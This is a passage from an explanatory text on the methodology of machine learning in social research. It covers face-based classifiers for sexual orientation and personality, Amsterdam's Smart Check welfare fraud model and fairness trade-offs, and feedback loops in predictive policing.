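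Two other researchers have since repeated the work with new photographs. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used 20,910 pictures from dating websites and got 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women, whereas the original study was more accurate for men. A model given only heavily blurred faces also beat chance, which is easier to explain by colouring, grooming and lighting than by the shape of the jaw. But Leuner found no correlation between head position and sexual orientation, which counts against the theory about camera angles. Kosinski and Wang list a 2022 paper by a different Wang, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, as another successful replication, although its title attributes the result to presentation.

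The original study's exact accuracy is uncertain. Gelman's *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* reports an anonymous reanalysis of the data Wang and Kosinski posted online, in which no AUC was above 0.57 after the data were shuffled and the selection of photographs was repeated. The posted data contain some noise added to protect participants, but according to the accompanying notes it should make only a minimal difference. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis, so the replications with new photographs are better evidence.

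Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers in such cases state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. This procedure gives three quite different results when applied to the photographs.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
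| Software can partly tell gay from straight people in photographs they post of themselves | New photographs are similar to the ones tested | Replications support it, though the accuracy varies |
| Their faces differ in shape | Grooming, expression, weight and camera angle do not explain the result | Disputed, because nobody in these studies measured faces under controlled conditions |
| Hormones in the womb cause the difference | The faces do differ in shape, and hormones are the reason | None of these studies measured hormones |

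Wang and Kosinski's warning about privacy depends only on the first of these conclusions, while the claim about hormones depends on all three. A government that persecutes gay people can use the software whether it detects jaws or eyeshadow. Some laws now restrict inferring sexual orientation from biometric data.

Kosinski and Wang now say that the study was not about the origins of sexual orientation and does not prove the hormone theory. Yet they still call the match with that theory perhaps the most important reason to believe that the classifier detects facial features. Self-presentation could explain much of the same pattern, because they also found that lesbians wore less makeup and that gay men had less facial hair. The match would be good evidence if self-presentation predicted a different pattern.

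Their comparison with human judges has a similar weakness. The judges did little better than guessing, and the paper concluded that faces contain information that the human brain cannot perceive. Calling Bullshit points out that the classifier had trained on thousands of labelled photographs, while the judges had no practice. People may see the baseball cap and the glasses but not know how much weight to give them.

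### Personality from a profile picture

More recent research has made similar claims about personality and careers. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with American MBA degrees. An algorithm scored each face on the "Big 5" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other researchers had trained the algorithm on photographs from volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire.

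Guenzel and colleagues ranked the graduates by how strongly their scores predicted high pay. Men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. After the researchers accounted for business school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph such as smiling and glasses, the gaps were 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. These remaining gaps are larger than the gap between White and Asian graduates in the same data.

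It is less clear whether the scores measure personality. In the algorithm's validation sample, their correlations with people's own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so they accounted for 2% to 13% of the variation in those answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, the possible links between face and personality include genes, hormones and how other people treat someone because of their looks. Guenzel and colleagues leave it to others to find out which of these mechanisms is responsible.

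The pay figures are also estimates. A data company calculated them from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, so the study links photographs to types of job rather than to actual salaries.

A simpler possible explanation is that recruiters prefer certain faces. Photographs would then predict careers even if they revealed nothing about character. The control for attractiveness removes only part of this effect, because someone can look competent or trustworthy without being attractive. Guenzel and colleagues found that photographs taken about eight years apart gave similar scores. This shows that the scores are reliable, but not that they measure personality, because a person's looks and style can be stable too.

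The 2026 version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* adds a more demanding test. It reports that people tend to work in occupations that value their traits, and that they earn more when the traits and the occupation match. Personality research predicts this pattern, which a general preference for good looks would not explain. But recruiters with fixed ideas of what a salesperson or an accountant looks like could also produce it. To separate the explanations, researchers could give some of the graduates a personality questionnaire. If the photographs predicted careers equally well among people with the same answers, the scores would probably be measuring something other than personality.

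Critics reject the whole approach. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compares the study to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the skull. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes the return of physiognomy as "ML-laundered junk science". McGill OSS's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* explains one common fault. If the photographs of criminals are mugshots and those of everyone else are not, a model can separate the two groups by lighting and background.

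Not all of this applies to the MBA study, because all the photographs in its main sample came from LinkedIn, and Guenzel and colleagues found that the algorithm's scores were stable whether or not people smiled. The objection about what the scores measure still applies. Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using the method to screen job applicants, although in their 2025 abstract they call it "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes".

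*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) makes a claim that is easier to defend. Its system, *GlanceFace*, predicts the impression that a face makes on other people, and such impressions do depend on faces, however unfair they are. The paper warns against treating the prediction as the person's real personality or using it for high-stakes decisions. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reports on a study in which popular chatbots also judged how trustworthy, competent or criminal people were from arbitrary features of their faces.

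### Explanations invented after the result

Radford and Joseph warn that explanations based only on a model's behaviour tend to become folk theory, common beliefs about people that seem to explain the result. A model always produces some output, and a researcher can nearly always think of a reason for it.

In the dating photographs, for example, the average straight man's face was darker than the average gay man's. Wang and Kosinski mentioned earlier research in which testosterone darkened the skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, so sunlight could explain the difference. They also warned against inventing a reason why straight men were more likely to work outdoors, since their survey had not covered this.

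Facial hair allowed a better test of the two explanations. If hormones before birth made gay men's beards sparser, the difference should persist throughout adulthood. In the survey, it was large among men under 31 but absent among men in their forties, which fashion explains better.

A similar dispute concerns a study of historical portraits by Safra and colleagues. They trained an algorithm to rate how trustworthy the faces looked, found that the ratings rose between 1500 and 2000, and concluded that people had come to trust each other more. Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, objects that methodological problems confound these claims. For instance, a change in how sitters wanted to look could produce the same trend without any change in trust.

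Testing many traits makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tests whether faces predict 18 personality traits when in fact they predict none, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. If the team then explains only the trait that tested positive, it will have a plausible theory for a result that arose by chance.

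### Predictions stated in advance

Radford and Joseph recommend deriving hypotheses from theory before looking at the output. Their main example is a study by Bamman and colleagues, who built a model that groups characters in novels into types. Any such model will produce groups, and a reader can usually think of something the members of each group have in common. Bamman and colleagues instead used literary theory to write tests of the form "character X is more like character Y than either is like character Z".

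A critic might predict, for example, that Wickham in *Pride and Prejudice* and Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility*, both charming and dishonest, are more alike than either is like Mr Darcy. Three characters form three pairs, so a model that assigned similarities at random would pass about a third of such tests. Its chance of passing at least eight out of ten independent tests would be about 0.3%. A model can also fail these tests, whereas an explanation written after seeing its groups is made to fit them.

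A model that passes the test has learned something that critics recognise, but the critics could still be wrong, and agreement with existing theory is not by itself a discovery.

Nelson used theory to reach a new conclusion. She drew on feminist theory and research on social networks to model the feminist movements in New York and Chicago, including who was connected to whom and which ideas they shared. The New York movement was more densely connected, and its ideas were closer to what people now call second-wave feminism. She argues that these dense connections let New York's feminists set the agenda in the 1960s and 1970s.

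Because Nelson began with theories about networks, she had a reason to measure density and knew what a difference in density would mean. But her comparison covers only two cities, which differed in many other ways. For example, New York's publishers and broadcasters might have spread local feminists' ideas regardless of how well connected those feminists were. Evidence from more cities would help separate these explanations.

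Researchers can also build an existing theory into a model and test whether adding to the theory improves the model. Joseph and colleagues did this with affect control theory's account of stereotypes, adding components based on a rival theory from cognitive psychology. The results suggested that the original account was incomplete.

### Using models to propose hypotheses

Researchers who state their predictions in advance and test only what theory suggests may miss patterns that nobody expected. Some recent methods use a model to find such patterns and then test them separately.

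Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict from a mugshot whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. To find out what the model had learned, they generated pairs of artificial faces, one with a higher predicted chance of jail than the other, and asked people to describe the difference. The descriptions suggested that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed and defendants with fuller faces.

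These were still guesses about what the model had learned, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate real mugshots for grooming and fullness of face. Both ratings helped predict judges' actual decisions and added information beyond demographic characteristics such as race.

Predicting a judge's decision is a better use of photographs than guessing at somebody's character, because the judge can see the defendant. But a correlation between appearance and the decision does not establish that appearance caused it. A well-groomed defendant may also have a supportive family or a better lawyer. Researchers could test the effect of appearance by giving people otherwise identical cases with different photographs, though the participants might not behave like judges in court.

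Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, apply a similar idea to text. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that converts a text's embedding into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. Each number is then more likely to correspond to one recognisable idea. The method has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on a collection of texts, such as news headlines.
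2. Select the numbers that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click.
3. Have a language model read headlines for which a number is high and low, and describe the difference. One description was "mentions being surprised or shocked".
4. Have a language model mark which headlines in a held-out set fit the description, and test whether those marks predict clicks.

The held-out test matters because a plausible description can still misstate what the number represents. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the alternatives. It also suggested new differences between the parties in speeches to Congress.

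The test relies on a language model's labels, and labelling errors can reverse a result. It also shows only that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks, perhaps because their stories are more surprising. A news site could test whether mentioning surprise itself increases clicks by writing two headlines for the same story, only one of which mentions surprise, and showing each to a random half of its readers.

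## Deciding what counts as fair and correcting for it

A model with a good overall score can still make more mistakes about one group of people than another. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure these differences and hundreds of methods for reducing them. To choose among them, a team has to decide which mistakes matter, which groups to compare, and whether the labels are equally trustworthy for each group. Amsterdam faced these decisions when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and disclosed enough for outsiders to examine what it did.

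### Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and be right more often, without bias against vulnerable groups.

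The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The 15 features included earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. It flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56.

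The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. That objection would apply even if the model treated every group alike.

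### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the model before the city tried to correct it. The table compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | 18.5 |
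| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | 4.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | 18.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | 6.3 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

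The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, reasoning that investigating people without cause harms them and that each group should bear the same amount of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

The published figures also imply a base rate for each group, meaning the share of applications labelled as worth investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not need investigating. This is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates are 47% and 60%. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so these figures probably describe a selected set of files rather than all applicants.

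Because the base rates differ, equalizing the city's measure across the two groups would still leave non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.70%, such a non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.70/40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

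### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The same problem had already caused a dispute in the United States over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both findings could be true, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

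$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

This rearranges the formula for precision from the comparison of the Dutch birth models. FPR is the false positive rate, $p$ is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses, so $1-\text{FNR}$ is recall.

In Amsterdam, precision was 60.4% for Dutch applicants and 66.7% for non-Dutch applicants, and recall was 44.4% and 59.2%. The identity gives:

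- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

These match the published false positive rates because all the numbers come from the same counts, but the calculation separates the sources of the gap. The non-Dutch false positive rate was 1.70 times the Dutch rate. The base rates contributed a factor of 1.67 and recall a factor of 1.33, while better precision for non-Dutch applicants narrowed the gap, with a factor of 0.76.

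If two groups have different base rates, their precision, recall and false positive rates cannot all be equal unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. For example, if the city had required a precision of 66.7% and a false positive rate of 25.9% for both groups, the model would have had to identify 58% of the Dutch applications that were worth investigating but only 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

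The identity does not imply that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, as Lighthouse Reports claims when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. Suppose a model with more informative features found 80% of the applications worth investigating in each group and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. The gap in false positive rates would disappear, and three other gaps would shrink, from 18.5 to 8.9 percentage points in the share flagged, from 4.0 to 1.3 in false positive shares, and from 6.3 to 4.6 in false discovery rates.

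Such improvements are harder to get by adjusting a model without adding information. When Amsterdam reweighted its training data, the gap in false positive rates narrowed but the gap in false discovery rates grew.

### Conduct or labelling

The identity takes the base rates as given, but nobody knows why they differed. Non-Dutch applicants may have submitted more applications with real problems. Caseworkers may also have been quicker to label an application as worth investigating when the applicant was not Dutch.

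The figures fit either explanation. Suppose 47% of applications in both groups needed investigating, but caseworkers also wrongly labelled 24% of the remaining non-Dutch files as needing it. The recorded non-Dutch base rate would be 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.24, or about 60%, as in Amsterdam. Some of the non-Dutch applicants the model seemed to flag correctly would then have been flagged wrongly, and the true gap in false positive rates could be larger than the published one.

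Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that a dataset alone can never show why one group is labelled as fraudulent more often than another. Finding out takes outside knowledge of how the labels came about. The groups may, for example, make different kinds of mistakes. If people who are not native speakers of Dutch misread the forms more often, a label that mixes honest errors with fraud will make them look less honest.

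The city checked the people its caseworkers had flagged and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. This is indirect evidence against the simplest version of the labelling explanation, in which caseworkers were harsher on foreigners. But other city staff decided which flags were wrong, and any prejudice they shared with the caseworkers would not show up in the comparison.

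### Reweighting the training data

The city's first model, tested in 2022, was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team responded by changing how much each past investigation counted in training. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the others, it did the reverse.

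A common version of this method multiplies each case by

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $g$ is the group and $y$ is the label. Cases get more weight if their combination of group and label is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. The table applies the formula to the base rates of 47% and 60%, assuming equally large groups.

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
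|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Non-Dutch | 0.89 | 1.16 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 53%, so a feature no longer helps the model predict the outcome merely by indicating nationality.

The formula is designed to remove the whole difference in base rates. If the difference comes from prejudiced labels, that is a reasonable aim, but the weights reduce the influence of every non-Dutch file labelled as worth investigating, whether the label was right or wrong. If the difference comes from applicants' conduct, the weights cause the model to misestimate how often problems occur.

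In the city's test, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as intended. But full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, were now at an even greater disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to narrower groups, such as migrant women. This is hard to check because such groups are small. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 groups, so even 1,600 applications would average only 50 per group.

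### The pilot and its failure

The city had reason to be optimistic because internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city also reported in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

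These results are well documented, but their causes are less certain. The best-supported explanation is that the model flagged too many applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only 7%. If only 7% of ordinary applications needed investigating and the model kept its original error rates for Dutch applicants, it would flag 27% of them. Lighthouse Reports concludes from the many false positives in the pilot that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem, but nobody reran the pilot with a higher threshold to confirm this.

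Neither a low threshold nor overcorrection from the reweighting explains why the bias changed direction. In the earlier test, the reweighted model had treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally. It had also still been harder on men, and the city never adjusted it for gender. Something else must have differed between the test and the pilot.

The test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the mix of applicants may have changed since then. Investigators may also have judged files differently once their decisions affected people, which the decisions made during the test did not. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

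Chance could also explain at least the difference between men and women. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of 3.1 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, just outside the margin of 4.1. The evidence is also limited because the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data or fully reproduce its earlier results.

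### What a group category is

Measuring fairness between groups requires deciding who belongs to which group, and the choice can change the result. In the first test, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, while applicants with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities. A German applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group in the first comparison and the advantaged group in the second. A Dutch citizen with Surinamese parents counts as Dutch in the first and Western in the second, even if a caseworker reacts to their foreign-sounding name.

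Race and ethnicity raise a further difficulty for anyone who wants to know what causes a gap. Many statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if one could imagine changing it while leaving the rest alone, and no experimenter can assign people a race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, reply that race is not one fixed trait. It is a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, and researchers can study some of these separately. They propose two research designs, each of which would help with the open question in Amsterdam:

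- Researchers can vary a racial cue. The city could give caseworkers identical applications under Dutch and foreign names. If they labelled the foreign names as suspicious more often, part of the gap in base rates would come from labelling.
- Researchers can vary one element within a group. The city could offer translated forms to a random half of its non-Dutch applicants. If their applications then contained fewer problems, part of the gap would come from language.

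Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had suggested the narrower solution of studying the effect of perceived race rather than race itself. This suits the experiment with names, since a caseworker can react only to the race they infer from the file.

The critics doubt that such experiments measure the effect of race. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses Sen and Wasow's approach but suggests that researchers change the conditions in which people encounter race, rather than race itself or the sticks. *Causal agnosticism about race* argues that race often violates the conditions for calling something a cause, so researchers may reasonably withhold judgement. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) objects to treating discrimination as whatever remains of a racial gap after accounting for inequality in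 things like housing and education. It argues that no statistical method can spare researchers from making theoretical and moral judgements about what race and discrimination are.

The experiment with names would be worth running whichever of these views one holds, because it would show whether the labels could be trusted. It would not settle whether a model should count the number of past addresses against people who have had trouble finding a stable home, possibly because landlords discriminated against them. People who regard housing as part of what race involves will see that feature as carrying discrimination into the model, while people who define race by appearance or ancestry may see it as neutral.

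Theory can also suggest which groups to test for bias. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) examine a welfare model in Rotterdam that used 315 variables, including language courses, household composition and indicators related to motherhood. They trace these categories to a long history of official suspicion towards single and migrant mothers, and argue that the city could have spotted the bias by studying the categories before it used the model. They made this argument in hindsight, after journalists had exposed the bias.

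Smart Check is a somewhat better test of the idea. Amsterdam did not check whether its model was biased against parents, although anyone who knew that history would have had a reason to. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was biased against them.

### The case for fairness methods

Measuring fairness was still useful in the pilot. The first test revealed a large bias that staff could not have seen by reading the list of features. Measurements during the pilot led the city to stop after a few months, when the model had screened only about 1,600 people. By contrast, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm for risk profiling, lasted six years and led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents.

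The tests also revealed bias among the caseworkers, which the city had not set out to look for. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, told the Pulitzer Center that abandoning the model was a decision to return to a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare system but has repeatedly postponed it. A somewhat unfair model may still be an improvement if the caseworkers it replaces are less fair. The pilot could not show whether this was true of Smart Check, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

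Chouldechova also finds more room for compromise than the identity might suggest. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending. Equalising false positive rates while keeping precision exactly equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Allowing precision to differ by a few percentage points makes many more combinations of error rates possible. She adds that gaps in police records affect these calculations.

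### Why they are not enough

Weerts accepts that group comparisons are useful for finding and investigating differences. For example, if a hiring model selects 60% of men and 33% of women, comparing people with similar experience may show that experience explains most of the gap. She objects to methods that treat fairness as a constraint, where a computer looks for the most accurate model whose error rates or selection rates are nearly equal across groups. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and that many of them do not serve the reason for wanting equality.

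One way to equalise error rates is to treat the better-off group worse. Amsterdam could have equalised its original false positive rates by raising the rate for Dutch applicants from 26% to 44%. The model would then have wrongly flagged about 95 more people for every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and no non-Dutch applicant would have benefited.

Weerts recommends finding out why the groups differ before changing the model, because different causes need different remedies.

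| Cause of the difference | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The model is worse at telling cases apart in one group | Collect more records of that group, or features that are more informative about it |
| The outcome or its labels are less valid for one group | Choose a better outcome, as with the health-cost algorithm, or collect new labels |
| The outcome really is more common in one group | Decide whether that justifies the difference in treatment, and try to reduce the cause |

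Error rates can be hard to measure when an office knows the truth only about the people it investigated. Checking a random sample of files would help, but some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed said inspectors see little point in checking files that are almost certainly in order.

None of the 14 used automatic methods for removing bias, and several were reluctant to. This is evidence about practice in Dutch public and semi-public bodies, not about whether the methods work. Weerts's case against these methods rests mainly on her reasoning about causes, which is sound but limited. Amsterdam used such a method without establishing why its base rates differed, but its experience cannot confirm her argument while the reversal in the pilot remains unexplained.

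Weerts thinks that fraud detection by algorithm should be possible in some cases if an organisation does it properly, but she questions whether it is worth the cost and suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of the money. About thirty organisations, including her university, helped write a guideline on profiling algorithms, which the Dutch standards body NEN has published, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026).

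De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city could use much of the same data. The serious error would then be missing an entitled person, so the first measure to compare between groups would be the false negative rate.

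## Tracing a failure back to the stage where it began

A fault may come to light several stages after it entered. The health-cost algorithm did its harm when the hospital chose patients for extra care, but the cause was the earlier choice of cost as a proxy for need. In Amsterdam, nobody has established which stage made Smart Check's bias change direction. An early error can get through the later stages in four ways:

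- The model inherits it, because the training labels and the held-out labels come from the same records.
- A good score hides it, because the team then has no reason to look further.
- Decisions amplify it, because they determine which data the next version of the model learns from.
- Missing information locks it in. If nobody wrote down how often police patrolled a street, nobody can work out later how many offences they missed there.

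Missed cases are especially hard to detect. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a transaction whose risk score should be 0.85 but is 0.62 because of outdated data. The lower score is below the threshold for review, so the transaction never gets the review that could reveal the mistake.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Police records can show all four mechanisms. Police learn of an offence only if an officer sees it or somebody reports it, and both depend on more than the amount of crime. Isaac (2018) reviews the evidence in *Human in the Loop*. In American surveys from 1973 to 2005, victims had reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. After New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, yearly arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 to 39,212, but possession itself is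 unlikely to have increased 21-fold.

A short formula connects the recorded rate with the true one. Let $p$ be the share of people who commit an offence in a year and $d$ the chance that police record an offender. Let $f$ be the chance that they wrongly record someone who did nothing. The recorded rate is then

$$r = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

In each of two hypothetical districts, north and south, 10% of residents commit an offence each year. Police record 60% of offenders in the north and 30% in the south, and never record an innocent person. The recorded rates are therefore 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% in the north and 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% in the south.

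Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

This requires $d$ and $f$, which the records do not contain. A recorded rate of 6% fits both an offence rate of 10% with 60% detection and an offence rate of 20% with 30% detection. More records make the estimate of $r$ more precise but give no information about $d$.

### The error at each stage

Each district has 10,000 residents, so police record 600 offenders in the north and 300 in the south. The city commissions a model to help decide where to patrol.

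1. Problem selection. The city wants to prevent offences, but its data can answer only where police will record them.
2. Outcome definition. The team predicts whether a resident will have a recorded offence. The error enters here, because an offender in the north is twice as likely to have one.
3. Data selection. The team adds five earlier years of records. Policing was the same then, so the ratio is still two to one.
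4. Feature engineering. Anything more common in the north, such as renting a home, looks like a sign of risk.
5. Annotation. Staff check the offence codes against the case files and agree almost perfectly. No file exists for the offences that police missed.
6. Model construction. The model predicts 6% for the north and 3% for the south, and the next year's records match.

A model that predicted the true offending rate of 10% in both districts would do worse on those records. If the recorded rate is $r$ and a model predicts $q$ for everyone, its expected squared error is $r(1-r) + (r-q)^2$. Averaged over the two districts, this is 0.043 for the biased model and 0.046 for the model that predicts the true rate, so a team that chose by accuracy on those records would choose the biased model.

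Later checks would not help either. A feature attribution would correctly show that the model relies on district. A fairness test would show that the model is equally accurate in both places, because the test would count 400 undetected offenders in the north and 700 in the south as innocent.

### Patrols that follow the records

What happens next depends on how the city uses the predictions. Assume the city has 90 officers, 60 in the north and 30 in the south, and each officer detects 1% of the offenders in their district. Assume also that patrols do not change how many people offend.

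If the city divides its officers in proportion to the previous year's records, it will keep 60 in the north and 30 in the south forever. The error persists but does not grow unless the city reacts more strongly, for example by moving ten officers each year to the district with more records.

| Year | Officers (north / south) | Recorded offenders (north / south) | Recorded rate (north / south) | True rate in both |
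|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 30 | 600 / 300 | 6% / 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 70 / 20 | 700 / 200 | 7% / 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 80 / 10 | 800 / 100 | 8% / 1% | 10% |

By the third year, the north appears to have eight times as much crime as the south. Each year's records seem to justify the previous year's move, and the citywide total stays at 900, so the problem doesn't show up there.

Dividing each district's records by its number of officers exposes the error, because both districts have ten recorded offenders per officer every year. The city can do this only if it kept a log of its deployments, and the correction works only if officers in the two districts are equally likely to notice an offence.

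### Simulated loops in Oakland and Baltimore

PredPol, an American company, sold software that predicts where crime will occur. Its published algorithm divides a city into small boxes and estimates the crime rate in box $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_n$ is the box's long-term rate. Each recorded crime, at time $t_i$, adds an increase that fades with time. The parameters $\theta$ and $\omega$ control its size and how fast it fades. The formula takes no account of how many officers were there to record the crimes.

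In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

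To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the increased counts back into the algorithm. It predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

The comparison assumes that drug crime occurs in proportion to where users live and that national survey patterns hold in Oakland. It is also hypothetical because, as The Markup (2021) points out, the comparison used no predictions that PredPol had actually made. Lum responds to the first assumption in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, where she says that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She adds that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is true, but the result depends on the 20%, which is an assumption about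 how officers behave.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as an urn with red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of colors in the urn settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls. An urn that starts with 600 red and 300 black will probably stay close to two-thirds red, much like the city that divides its officers in proportion to records. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate, because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball leads to more visits.

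The drift can take a very long time. If the areas start with equal numbers of balls, the urn has to grow billions of times over before 90% of visits go to the area with slightly more crime. The drift is much faster if old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. When Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's figures for Oakland and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, within 1,000 simulated days the officer was going only to the area with more crime.

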